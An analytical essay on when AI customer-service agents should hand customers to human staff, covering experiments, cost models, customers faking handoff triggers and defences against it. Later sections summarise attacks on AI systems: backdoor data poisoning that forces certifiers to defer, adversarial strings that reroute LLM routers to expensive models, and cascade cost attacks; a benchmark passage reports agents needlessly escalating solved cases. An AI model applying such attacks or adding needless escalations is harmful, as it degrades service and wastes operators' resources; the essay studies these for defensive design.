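They first surveyed 400 people, in two rounds, about a recent contact with customer service. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of people who dealt with staff. But the chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while staff had resolved 79% to 87%. Today's AI agents would probably do better than those chatbots. The invented bank's staff resolve 95% of cases. If they resolved only 79% to 87%, as in the survey, the bank's handoff threshold would rise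 from 35% to between 43% and 51%.

In the first experiment, participants could wait in line for a live agent, who always resolved their request. Or they could start immediately with a chatbot, which had a known chance of resolving it, and join the line only if the chatbot failed. Suppose the wait, the chatbot and the agent each take 20 seconds. Choosing the agent then takes 40 seconds. Choosing the chatbot takes 20 seconds, plus another 40 if it fails, which averages 40 seconds if the chatbot succeeds half the time and 30 if it succeeds 75% of the time.

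Each participant made 33 of these choices, in three sets of 11. The sets varied the chatbot's success rate, the time it took and the wait after it failed. In each set, the agent was quicker on average in the first five choices, the chatbot was quicker in the last five, and the two tied in the sixth. Someone who cared only about saving time would choose the chatbot 5.5 times out of 11, counting the tie as half. The experimenters then picked one choice from each set at random and made the participant go through it in real time. Payment was fixed, so participants who chose a slower option spent more time for the same money.

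Kagan and colleagues recruited 771 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 597 of them passed the comprehension and consistency checks. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the choice, with either short waits or waits twice as long.

In the simplest version, participants chose between two unlabelled options, one with a single service stage and one that always had two, and knew how long each would take. They still picked the two-stage option only 4.47 times out of 11 on average when waits were short, and 4.32 when waits were long. With no mention of chatbots and no uncertainty, participants could not have been avoiding either, so it seems that people simply dislike going through a second stage. Kagan and colleagues call this transfer aversion.

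The next version brought back the chance that the first stage would fail, without adding any labels. Participants chose the two-stage option even less often, although the average times were the same. This is risk aversion over time instead of money. Kagan and colleagues call the two effects together gatekeeper aversion, meaning that people avoid starting with a stage that might fail and pass them on.

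The last version told participants that they were choosing between a chatbot and a live agent. This reduced chatbot use further when waits were long, although the result was only just statistically significant, and made no detectable difference when waits were short. Across all versions, when the two-stage option would have saved time, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time savings alone would predict. The labels accounted for at most 10 points of that gap.

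Participants showed no general dislike of machines. In two preliminary tests where the person and the chatbot performed identically and followed the same steps, about half of participants chose the person (56 of 113 and 49 of 100). Kagan and colleagues conclude that aversion to algorithms mostly amplifies aversion to gatekeepers, and they expect it to shrink as chatbots catch up with staff.

Experiments that only used labels may have underestimated this effect. In another experiment, with 177 participants after checks, research assistants played the live agent in a real chat, and chatbot use fell by 7 percentage points compared with the labelled version. It fell by almost 10 in a variant where participants held down a button while the agent "served" them.

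### What makes people more willing to try the bot

Kagan and colleagues also tested two remedies with new participants, 427 of whom remained after checks. One remedy, showing the average total time for each option, made people choose the chatbot more often when waits were long, by up to 20 percentage points, but had no clear effect when waits were short.

The other remedy was to have the chatbot tell users when it could not resolve a request. The comparison chatbot always suggested a solution, right or wrong. With short waits, people chose the chatbot that disclosed failures 5 to 10 percentage points more often in the cases where it would save time. With long waits, disclosure made no clear difference. Telling customers "I can't do this" still looks worthwhile, since a wrong solution also wastes their time.

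A model based on these choices suggests that a third measure would save even more. Giving customers whose chatbot failed a 10% shorter wait for staff than those who went straight to the line would cut staffing costs by an estimated 11.5% to 14.7% at best, depending on the chatbot's quality. Combining all three measures raised the estimate to as much as 19.7%. The savings were largest in moderately busy systems, because customers already avoid the chatbot when staff are free and use it when the line is very long. No real service centre has confirmed these savings. The journal version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, concludes that a firm adding a chatbot should also rethink its staffing and queues.

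Participants in the paid experiment waited only 40 seconds and knew the chatbot's exact chance of success. A customer chasing a missing payment is in a different situation and never knows those odds, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The basic preference probably does, so operators should read a request for a person as a sign that the customer wants to avoid the chatbot, and as much weaker evidence that the chatbot would fail.

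Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice to customer service managers, found a similar reluctance when it surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. About half (49%) said they would have accepted a chatbot if offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they contacted a company. Some companies may not have offered a chatbot, so the gap doesn't prove that customers avoided them. Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, so many of them were not avoiding AI in general.

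Only 27% of survey respondents said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% called access to a person essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. People don't always do what they say in surveys. But if the 27% is even roughly right, trapping a customer with the AI once does harm that the bank's figures leave out, because that customer may ask for staff next time too, even for a balance the AI could have read out in seconds.

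### Needless handoffs that nobody tried to cause

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that customers who asked for reasons could prompt AI agents to hand them to staff needlessly. The researchers gave 20 language models the same 132 customer service tasks, with another language model playing each kind of customer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves, but in only 72.0% of those with customers who asked for reasons.

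In one case, the policy told the agent to restore the customer's service and close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models restored the service correctly and then transferred the customer to a manager anyway. At the invented bank, a handoff like this would waste the full $6 of staff time because the problem would already be solved.

These customers were simulated, and each type combined several traits, so the test can't show that asking "why" was the only cause. If real customers have the same effect, someone who wants to reach a person might only need to keep asking the agent to justify itself, rather than mumble or lie.

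### What happened when staff took over at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment is the most detailed evidence on what a handoff achieves. Wang and colleagues compared 302 workers who supervised the AI with 345 who handled all their chats themselves. Alibaba assigned the workers at random. The trial lasted 17 days, after two weeks in which neither group had the AI. Standard issues eligible for the AI made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data, and workers in the AI group handled the rest of their chats as usual.

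Wang and colleagues measured how long each chat took, how customers rated it from 1 to 5, and whether they contacted Alibaba again about the same issue within seven days. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Even before the trial, customers made repeat contact after about 44% of chats. Some may have been following up, but the rate suggests that staff resolved far fewer than 95% of problems.

The AI cut the average duration of eligible chats by about 15% and their average rating by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues count as no effect because it could be due to chance. That seems slightly generous to the AI, because the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The AI may have left a few more problems unsolved.

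To find out when handoffs helped, the researchers paired each AI-started chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled throughout. They matched chats on the type of issue, the customer's history, the worker's record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. The table gives the differences between the AI-started chats and their matches.

| How the AI's chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
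|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called in staff because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called in staff because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Staff took over on their own judgement | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

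(Wang and colleagues give somewhat different percentages for duration, such as 64.6% instead of 48% in the last row, because they read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. The table converts them.)

Handoffs worked well when the AI reached the limit of its abilities. These chats took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start, and no more likely to get in touch again. Chats that the AI finished alone took about half the usual time and led to no more repeat contacts, which suggests that the AI solved problems about as often as a person. Yet customers rated these chats almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated.

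### Handoffs that come too late

Handoffs prompted by frustration turned out worst. They tended to happen late in the chat, after the customer had become increasingly upset. Staff sent an average of 8.9 messages after these handoffs, compared with 10.0 after those the algorithm triggered for technical reasons. A language model that rated the messages classified 44% of the staff as communicating proactively, compared with 58% in the technical cases, but rated them as equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff put in less effort because they thought these customers could not be helped.

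One message fewer is a small difference, though. The bigger problem is that the algorithm selected these chats because the customer had become upset, while the matched chats were only similar at the start. Many of the customers in the matched chats presumably stayed calm. Angry customers may give lower ratings and come back more often whoever serves them, so the late handoff probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

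The chats where staff stepped in on their own judgement offer some support for acting early. Staff usually stepped in sooner in these chats, while customers were less upset, and the results were better. But staff chose which chats to take, and may have picked ones they could help successfully. A more reliable test would be to make the frustration trigger more sensitive in a random half of chats and check whether those customers were better served.

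Suppose that late handoffs raise the failure rate of the invented bank's staff from 5% to 11%, an increase the same size as the one in repeat contacts at Alibaba. A late handoff would then cost an average of $8.20 instead of $7, and Chow's rule would set a threshold of 41% for these cases instead of 35%. On its own, the higher threshold would make the bank more reluctant to hand over customers who had already waited too long. The bank would do better to hand them over earlier, while its staff can still do a good job.

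Waiting until customers are furious before handing them to a person is also a bad idea, because it gives calm customers with real problems a reason to act furious.

### Effects on the other customers

The AI also changed how staff treated customers it never dealt with. In chats that were not eligible for the AI, workers in the AI group finished 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher than those in the other group. They typically had about three chats open at a time, and they switched away from the ineligible ones less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI freed up attention for the customers who most needed a person.

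That explanation is plausible, but the AI could take only a small share of the chats, and staff took over 65% of those it started, so it can't have freed up much time. Pay may have contributed, since Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus for chats that staff handled in full but not for those eligible for the AI. Staff may therefore have had a reason to concentrate on the chats they handled in full. Across all chats, the gain and loss in ratings roughly cancelled out, leaving a small increase that could be due to chance.

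Alibaba could instead assign supervision to a dedicated team. Wang and colleagues expect that such a team would notice frustration sooner but spend all day with customers the AI had already annoyed, and might lose touch with ordinary service work. Nobody has yet tested the two arrangements against each other.

### Spotting a hard case before it goes wrong

An operator can also act earlier, based on the structure of the request instead of the customer's mood. Chen and colleagues built a router that does this. After each customer message, the language model that runs the service labels the conversation simple or complex. A complex request might involve several orders, or include a fallback such as an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund if it isn't. Once a conversation is labelled complex, the model follows a stricter process until the end instead of handing the customer to a person.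 It can ask about conflicting instructions before it acts, and it must recheck any change to the company's records before making it.

Chen and colleagues tested the router on 114 simulated retail tasks, running each four times. A task passed if the AI succeeded at least three times. They had already identified 61 tasks where the customer's instructions, the company's records or the necessary actions might conflict. The table shows how many tasks passed without and with the router. The figures for the other 53 tasks are the totals minus the figures for those 61.

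| AI agent and simulated customer | 61 conflicted tasks | 53 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 serving Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 serving Gemini 2.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 serving Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The router helped with conflicted tasks in all three set-ups. But ChatGPT 5.5 passed 12 fewer of the other tasks, which more than offset its gain. Chen and colleagues say one should expect mixed overall results from a method aimed at difficult requests. However, a method that leaves routine requests alone shouldn't make them fail more often, so either the extra checks interfered with them or the results are noisy. Noise may also explain part of the gains, because in the first set-up the stricter process applied to only 29 of the 244 runs of conflicted tasks.

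The timing of the conflicts is more useful for a handoff policy. In most conversations the router escalated, the first message looked routine. The difficulty appeared only after the AI looked up the customer's records, found that an item was unavailable, or heard the customer change their mind. A bank that decides on handoffs from the first message alone would miss many such cases. If it checked again after each lookup, it could bring in staff before the AI cancelled the wrong payment.

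Customers also gain little by gaming the router, because those who invent a complicated request in the hope of reaching a person will only get a bot that asks more questions.

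## When users can fake the signal that triggers a handoff

Faking a trigger takes some effort, and the customer usually has to wait for a person. A customer who weighs this up will fake only if they expect a person to do much better than the AI. A short calculation shows which customers have a reason to fake.

### Who has a reason to fake

Suppose that faking is the only way to reach a person. A user then has a reason to fake when

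(q − p) × V > w + k.

Here q is the chance that a person would solve the problem, and p is the user's estimate of the chance that the AI would. V is what a solution is worth to the user, w is the cost of the extra wait, and k is the cost of faking, including any discomfort about lying. For the invented bank, the illustrative values are $20 for V, $4 for w and $1 for k. Its staff solve 95% of problems, so q is 95%.

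| Illustrative customer | AI's chance, as the customer sees it | Expected gain from a person | Wait plus faking | Fakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, knows the AI's limits | 30% | 0.65 × $20 = $13 | $5 | Yes |
| Routine problem, knows the AI works | 95% | $0 | $5 | No |
| Routine problem, thinks the AI works half the time | 50% | 0.45 × $20 = $9 | $5 | Yes |

The customer in the last row spends $5 in waiting and effort and ends up no better off. With these figures, anyone who thinks the AI has less than a 70% chance of succeeding will fake the signal, whatever the AI's real success rate. Customers rarely know that rate, and the chatbots in Kagan and colleagues' surveys failed more than half the time, so a low guess is understandable.

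Some forced handoffs are worth having. A customer with a hard problem gains $13, while the handoff costs $6 in staff time, $4 in waiting and $1 in faking, for a net gain of $2 across everyone affected. When a routine customer fakes, the full $11 is wasted. The bank's detector misses 900 hard contacts a day, and if all of those customers faked, the total net gain would be $1,800. Just 164 routine fakers, about 2.5% of the routine contacts that the AI keeps, would cancel that out. Whether faking does harm overall therefore depends heavily on how many routine customers underrate the AI.

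The cost of faking also differs between people. Someone who hates lying, or has never heard of the tricks, might have a k of $10. Faking would then cost them $14 in all, more than the $13 they would gain, so they stay stuck with the AI while a bolder customer with the same problem reaches a human.

If customers could get a person just as quickly by asking, nobody would pay the extra $1 to fake the signal. But they might still fake it if that got them a person sooner. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, a South African study, describes patients who had worked out which symptoms moved them up the queue. By complaining of chest pain or shortness of breath, for example, they got a yellow or orange rating instead of green, and green patients often waited many hours. Doctors noticed during the consultation that the complaint and the rating didn't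 match, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. A bank that answers fraud reports first, and then helps with whatever the caller really wants, would reward the same trick.

Users can also give up. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyses a provider that tries a cheap model first and may escalate to a better one, and a user who decides after each failure whether to try again or leave. If only the better model is worth the user's time, the user keeps trying as long as the chance of escalation is high enough, though a small chance can suffice. For example, suppose each further attempt with the bank's AI costs a customer $1 more than it is worth, and reaching a person is worth $15 after accounting for the wait. Mahmood's formula then has the customer keep trying if the chance of a transfer after each failure is above about 6%. The bank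 would find it hard to tell this customer from one who is deliberately using up the system's allowed attempts.

### A game in which deferral discourages cheating

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can game by changing how they appear. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds deferral to this problem and models it as a leader-follower game. The decision-maker announces a rule and sticks to it, and each person then decides whether to change the information the rule uses. For example, a job seeker might lie on a CV to get past a filter.

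A person in the game gains 1 if the rule accepts them and nothing if it rejects them or defers. They lose some amount for any change to their appearance, and more for bigger changes. The decision-maker loses 1 for each wrong decision and a smaller amount, c, for each deferral.

Alkarmi and colleagues first prove that a decision-maker who defers in the best possible way never does worse than one who can't defer, because never deferring is one of the available rules.

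They then work through a case where each person has a single score, and scores are spread evenly across the population from −2 to 2. Only people above zero are qualified. The cost of moving a score rises with the square of the distance, so each person will move theirs by at most some distance K to get accepted, where K is between 0 and 2.

Without deferral, the rule accepts everyone at zero or above. Unqualified people within K of zero move up to zero and are accepted. They make up K/4 of the population, so the decision-maker's loss is K/4.

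When deferral is allowed and c is below 0.5, the best rule accepts only scores of K or more and defers on everything between −K and K. An unqualified person would have to move further than K to be accepted, which isn't worth it. Qualified people between 0 and K do move up to K, and the rule rightly accepts them. The rule then defers only on unqualified people between −K and 0, so the loss falls to cK/4. For example, if K is 1 and c is 0.3, the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.075.

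This improvement makes things harder for some qualified people. Without deferral, they could get in without exaggerating, but with it, those near the line have to exaggerate. In this example, manipulation averaged over the population is K²/8 with or without deferral, but with deferral qualified people do all of it. Alkarmi and colleagues count only manipulation by unqualified people, which falls to zero, and that seems a generous way to score the result.

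Deferral also stops working as a deterrent when manipulation is easy. If K is 3 and c is still below 0.5, the share of the population who are unqualified and cheat falls from a half to a quarter, but those who still cheat have to manipulate more, so average manipulation by unqualified people rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that simply deferring less is never a decision-maker's best response to expected cheating, as long as the classifier's answers track people's real chances of being qualified. In their simulations, the best deferral zone was always wider when people cheated.

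### When the handoff is the prize

That advice depends on users gaining nothing when the AI defers to a human. This is reasonable for malware writers, one of the uses Alkarmi and colleagues have in mind, because an analyst's inspection doesn't help them. It is also reasonable for a fraudster whose payment is held for review, unless they think they can persuade the reviewer to approve it. But a bank customer who wants to talk to a person gets what they want when the AI defers.

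Deferral is still guaranteed to do no harm when customers can fake the signal. The bank can choose never to hand over, so its best policy with handoffs is at least as good as having none. But this guarantee requires the bank to predict correctly how customers will react to the policy, which is difficult.

The deterrent effect can reverse. Suppose a bank's phone system hands callers to a person after a set number of failed attempts, and each garbled attempt costs the caller $1 in effort. A routine customer expects reaching a person to be worth $9, or $5 after subtracting the wait. With a limit of five attempts, faking only breaks even. If the bank cuts the limit to two to help callers the system can't understand, the same customer gains $3 by faking and starts mumbling on purpose.

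Faking also gives the bank a reason to hand over fewer customers, which Alkarmi and colleagues rule out in their game. Suppose the bank hands over whenever the AI's apparent chance of failure is above 35%, as Chow's rule recommends, and customers can inflate that figure at a cost of $1 for every 10 points. Customers who know their real chance of failure will inflate the figure if that chance is above about 28%. To bring the real cut-off back to 35%, the bank would have to raise its stated threshold to 55%. An honest customer with a 50% chance of failure, whom the bank would have handed over if nobody faked, would then be stuck with the AI unless they paid to fake too.

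### Attacks on systems that defer

Early work on the security of deferral assumed that deferring is safe. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, starts from the premise that when someone has tampered with an input to fool a classifier, declining to answer is often less harmful than answering wrongly. The simplest method in the paper declines whenever an input lies close to the boundary between two answers.

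Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, pointed out that an attacker may want the system to decline to answer. They studied systems that answer only when they can prove that small changes to the input would not change the answer. Everything else goes to a fallback, which may be a human operator. Their attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden mark, added to an input later, makes the proof fail. Tampering with 1% of the data cut the share of provable answers by up to 95 percentage points, and the existing defences they tried did little or nothing. Few bank customers can tamper with training data, but the result shows that an attacker can overload the fallback without making the AI give a wrong answer.

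Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the component that decides who gets each case. Their attacker makes small, calculated changes to the input so that the case goes either to anyone but the best choice or to one expert the attacker has picked. They suggest that an accomplice could use the second attack to steer extra cases to a specialist who is paid per case.

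One test of this attack used photographs in 100 categories, with a model and three simulated experts, one of whom knew only a few categories. A standard deferral system got 72.8% right on normal photographs. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when the attack aimed for any wrong choice, and to 13.4% when it sent cases to the weak expert. A version trained to resist such attacks got 49.8% and 64.8% right under the same two attacks, respectively, but only 67.0% on normal photographs.

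Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. By those figures, the resistant version gets more photographs right overall only if attackers have altered more than about 10% of them (with the weak-expert attack) or 15% (with the other attack). On a second task, finding objects in pictures, the protection lowered the score by only half a point, so it would be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

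This kind of training would do little to stop most customers' tricks, because it protects against small changes that don't change the input's true content. A customer who invents a fraud report changes the content itself, and a good invented report reads just like a real one.

### Forcing a router to use the expensive model

A closer parallel comes from routers, which send easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model. A handoff policy does the same with a person in place of the expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) looked for short strings of text that make a router treat any question as hard. They consider users who want to run up the operator's bill and users who want a better model than they paid for, which they call arbitrage. The second motive is very close to that of a customer who fakes a trigger.

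The tests covered four open-source routers, set to send about half of all questions to the expensive model. When the attacker knew how the router worked, a string moved between 73% and 100% of the cheap model's questions to the expensive one. Strings built on one router often worked on others, moving between 16% and 82% of the cheap model's multiple-choice questions.

The strings' effect varied widely across commercial routers. At Unify, they moved between 79% and 91% of the cheap model's questions to the expensive model on average, raising costs by a factor of 1.7. At NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%, but that service was already sending 82% of ordinary questions to the expensive model. At OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings moved every question, raising costs more than eightfold, and the rest had no effect. The companies may well have changed their routers since these tests in late 2024.

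The attack much improved accuracy only where the expensive model was far better than the cheaper one. On school maths problems, where the expensive model scored 57% and the cheaper one 33%, the attack raised the share of correct answers from 44–50% to 63–67%. On general knowledge questions, where they scored 66% and 64%, it made little difference. The faking formula likewise implies that a user gains nothing by forcing a handoff to someone who is no better than the AI.

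Each string worked on many questions, so one skilled person could make it and everyone else could copy it, much as callers already share tricks for phone menus. Telling the router that a question was hard did not work well, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a review of such systems, lists plain instructions in a user's message as a real risk. Both may be right, because Shafran and colleagues tested specialised scoring programs, and a language model that reads the whole conversation and decides when to hand over may be more susceptible to such instructions.

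The weakness was still there when Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same four kinds of router in *RerouteGuard*. An attacker who could see the router's scores succeeded more than 85% of the time in most cases. An attacker with no access to the target rerouted between 41% and 90% of the cheap model's maths questions, but had picked sample questions using the same four routers, so a real outsider would probably do worse.

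Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and another component checks whether the answer is good enough. Most customer service bots hand over to humans this way. By attacking the model and the checker together, they raised computing costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. They warn that attackers who did this at scale could degrade the service for everyone else. The problem would be worse with a human fallback, because an operator can rent more computers within minutes but can't hire and train staff that quickly.

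A sudden rise in escalations may have causes other than cheating. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that, with no attacker involved, one router sent all the simple maths questions and 92% of the simple coding questions to the expensive model.

### Defences, and how fakers get around them

One defence is to look for text that no normal person would write. Shafran and colleagues tried a filter that measures how unlikely each message is according to a language model. Against one of the routers, it caught 97% of the altered messages and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they built more natural-looking strings, the filter caught none of the altered messages. The new strings still rerouted at least half of the questions in every test.

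Zhang and colleagues trained a detector for these attacks. It compares each new message with four ordinary ones and decides by majority vote whether the message belongs with them. It caught almost every attack of the kinds it was trained on. When an attacker with full knowledge of the system designed strings to beat both the detector and the router, 26% to 32% got through.

An operator can also watch for users whose cases go to the expensive model unusually often, and set a stricter threshold for them. Shafran and colleagues note that some users really do have complicated questions, and that a determined attacker can open a new account for each question. Switching accounts is less of a problem at a bank, where opening one is slow. But a bank is more likely to restrict legitimate users, because a customer in the middle of a long dispute has to keep coming back.

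*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to game a rule when they don't know what it is. Keeping the triggers secret only makes their tricks fail more often. At the bank, a failed trick costs the customer $1. A customer with a hard problem, who gains $9 after the wait when the trick works, will keep trying unless it fails about 89% of the time. The routine customer who underrates the AI gives up once it fails 80% of the time. Partial secrecy could therefore deter some of the customers who don't need a person, but guides to the tricks would undo this effect. Secrecy also leaves honest customers unsure what to say.

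Checking a caller's claim is usually better than guessing whether the caller is sincere. If a customer reports a fraudulent payment, the bank's system can look for a recent payment that fits. This makes faking harder, though it won't catch everyone. A real victim may misremember the amount or date, so a mismatch should lead to another question, not a refusal.

### Most of the people a detector flags are innocent

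When few users fake the trigger, even a good detector will be wrong about most of the contacts it flags. Suppose 3% of the bank's 10,000 daily contacts involve a faked trigger, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative figures | Contacts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakers | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 485 | 9,215 |
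| **Total** | **10,000** | **755** | **9,245** |

Of the 755 people the detector flags, 485 (64%) are innocent. Most flags are wrong because honest customers outnumber fakers by more than 32 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. For nine in ten flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of honest customers.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues report over 99% accuracy and an average false alarm rate below 2.5%, but they tested their detector on equal numbers of attacks and normal messages. If only 1% of a service's messages were attacks, a detector with a 2.5% false alarm rate would flag about 248 normal messages for every 100 attacks, even if it caught every attack.

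The balance gets worse as fakers adapt. If they learned to avoid what the detector looks for and it caught only 30% of them, it would flag 90 fakers and still flag 485 honest customers. Honest customers can't adapt in the same way, because they aren't doing anything on purpose.

Refusing handoffs even to real fakers can hurt those with hard problems. By the bank's figures, turning away a faker with a routine problem saves $10 in staff time and waiting. Turning away one with a hard problem saves the same $10 but loses the $13 that the customer would have gained from human help. Refusing fakers would therefore save the bank money overall unless more than about 77% of them had hard problems. Nobody has measured that share, and even if refusal does save money, some of the savings come from leaving customers trapped with an unsolved problem.

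### Who gets wrongly flagged

If the 485 innocent people were representative of the bank's customers, about 146 of them would have hard problems. The true number would probably be higher, because garbled speech, repeated failures and odd requests are signs of needing help as well as of faking.

A fake has to resemble a real case to succeed, so a stricter detector will tend to flag real cases too. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Inside a router they examined, the altered questions were represented more like honest hard questions than honest easy ones, which is why the attack worked. Their detector also wrongly flagged 4% of honest hard questions, compared with an average of less than 2.5% on their other tests.

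Voice systems can also misjudge people with strong accents, speech impairments or bad phone lines, and an average error rate can hide how often a detector wrongly flags them. If 4% of the bank's honest customers, or 388 people a day, speak in a way that the system often misrecognises, and the detector flags half of them, that group accounts for 194 false alarms. The other 291 are spread over 9,312 customers, a rate of about 3%. The overall rate is still 5%, but this 4% of customers gets 40% of the false alarms.

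These errors can also recur for the same caller. Someone flagged because of a noisy line will probably get through on the next call, but someone with a stammer may be refused every time. If the bank also keeps a record of suspected fakers, each attempt will make that caller's history look worse. Typing instead of speaking would help some of these callers, but not those who also find typing hard or those flagged because the problem they are calling about is unusual.

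A bank that refuses handoffs to flagged callers may never learn from its own records when its detector is wrong, because no member of staff hears those callers' problems. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes a similar feedback loop in which a router rarely sends some kind of question to the better model, so it collects little evidence that the better model would have helped, and later training reinforces the mistake. None of the systems in the review deals with this, because they all learn from a fixed set of past data. The bank could check the detector by handing over a random share of flagged callers anyway and recording how many needed a person.

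## Giving users an open route to a person

An operator can remove most of the reason to fake a trigger by handing over anyone who plainly asks for a person. At the invented bank, mumbling would then take more effort than asking and put the customer in the same queue.

Honouring requests for a person also keeps the system's other signals informative. Once callers can ask for a person, most garbled speech will come from people the system can't understand. The bank no longer has to raise its stated threshold to allow for exaggeration, or run a detector for fakers that mostly flags innocent people.

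An open route to a person works only if asking for one gets customers as much as faking a trigger does, so the bank must not put unchecked fraud reports ahead of plain requests. The bank also has to recognise a request in whatever words or language the customer uses, at any point in the conversation. A customer who asks three times without being understood will conclude that asking doesn't work.

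### What a free request says about need

When customers can reach a person without waiting, a request is weak evidence that they need one. Under the formula for faking, a customer who faces a $4 wait and has no need to fake will ask if they think the AI has less than a 75% chance of solving their problem. With no wait, that threshold rises to 95%, the success rate of the bank's staff, so anyone who thinks a person would do even slightly better will ask. Kagan and colleagues found that people dislike starting with a stage that might pass them on, so some may ask even when they expect the AI to do just as well.

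A request for a person is more informative after the AI has had a chance to help. A customer who has received the same useless answer twice has much more reason to ask for a person than one who has just been told their balance.

### What open requests do for the bank

Suppose the bank keeps its baseline detector and also hands over anyone who asks, with enough staff to take every case straight away. The figures are again illustrative. The AI keeps 7,550 contacts a day and fails about 960 of them. Assume that all 960 customers notice the failure and ask for a person, and that one in twenty of the customers the AI would have served successfully, about 330, also ask. These requests add 1,295 handoffs.

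| Illustrative figures, per day | Baseline | With open requests |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | 2,450 | 3,745 |
| Containment rate | 75.5% | 62.6% |
| Unresolved problems | 1,085 | 187 |
| Resolution rate | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| Cost of the AI | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of staff | $14,700 | $22,470 |
| Cost of unresolved problems | $21,700 | $3,745 |
| **Total cost** | **$41,400** | **$31,215** |

The bank spends $7,770 more on staff and prevents almost 900 unresolved problems, which saves $10,185 overall. Each additional needless handoff costs $7, so about 1,450 of them would erase the saving over the baseline. At that point, 27% of the customers the AI would have served successfully would be asking for a person anyway. That could happen, since only about half of the customers in Gartner's survey said they would have accepted a chatbot if offered one.

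Chow's rule gives the same limit. Honouring requests saves money if the AI would fail more than 35% of the people who ask, and in this example it would fail 74%.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that every customer the AI fails will ask for a person. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about a refund deadline may not find out for weeks. But with the same 330 needless requests, the open route would still pay for itself if only about one in five of the customers the AI fails used it.

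Waiting matters more. If the wait for each extra handoff also cost the customer $4, the saving would fall to about $5,000, and about 450 more needless handoffs would eliminate it.

If customers always asked for a person when the AI failed them, the bank would be better off without its detector, which causes about 960 needless handoffs a day. Handing over only the customers who asked would cut the total cost to about $25,000. Relying on customers to ask would be rash, though, because the detector also catches people who don't realise something has gone wrong. The bank could keep the detector but only offer a person when it is less certain, so that customers who are happy with the AI can carry on.

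### When inconvenience sorts people by need

The bank might try to discourage needless requests for a person by adding friction, meaning any time, effort or inconvenience involved in reaching one. Economists have studied the same idea in welfare programmes, where a government wants to help people in need but can't directly see who they are. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that a programme can sometimes do more good by being inconvenient. They call a burden that benefits nobody directly an ordeal. Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples.

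Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit, and another would gain 10. If applying lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the first applies for a net gain of 89, while the second doesn't apply because they would lose 1.

A restriction can even leave the people it burdens better off. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, one person can earn twice as much per hour as another. The government wants to tax the high earner and pay the low earner, but if the payment is too generous, the high earner will work less and claim it too. With no limit on recipients' earnings, the largest payment that avoids this is 1.25 units of income. If the government cuts off payments to anyone earning more than 3.6 units, claiming becomes less attractive to the high earner, and the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner would prefer to earn more than 3.6, but the larger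 payment more than makes up for the limit. A bank could similarly use the money it saves by avoiding needless handoffs to give the customers it still hands off more staff time.

Ordeals help only if they burden impostors much more than the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a rule under which Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for some care only in hospital. Most very ill patients would want to be there anyway, so the rule was no burden to them, while it discouraged people with less need. But it also kept a little girl with viral encephalitis in hospital when she would rather have been at home, until President Reagan had the requirement waived. For a bank, the closest equivalent is to ask customers to do something that those with a real problem would do anyway, such as saying what is wrong.

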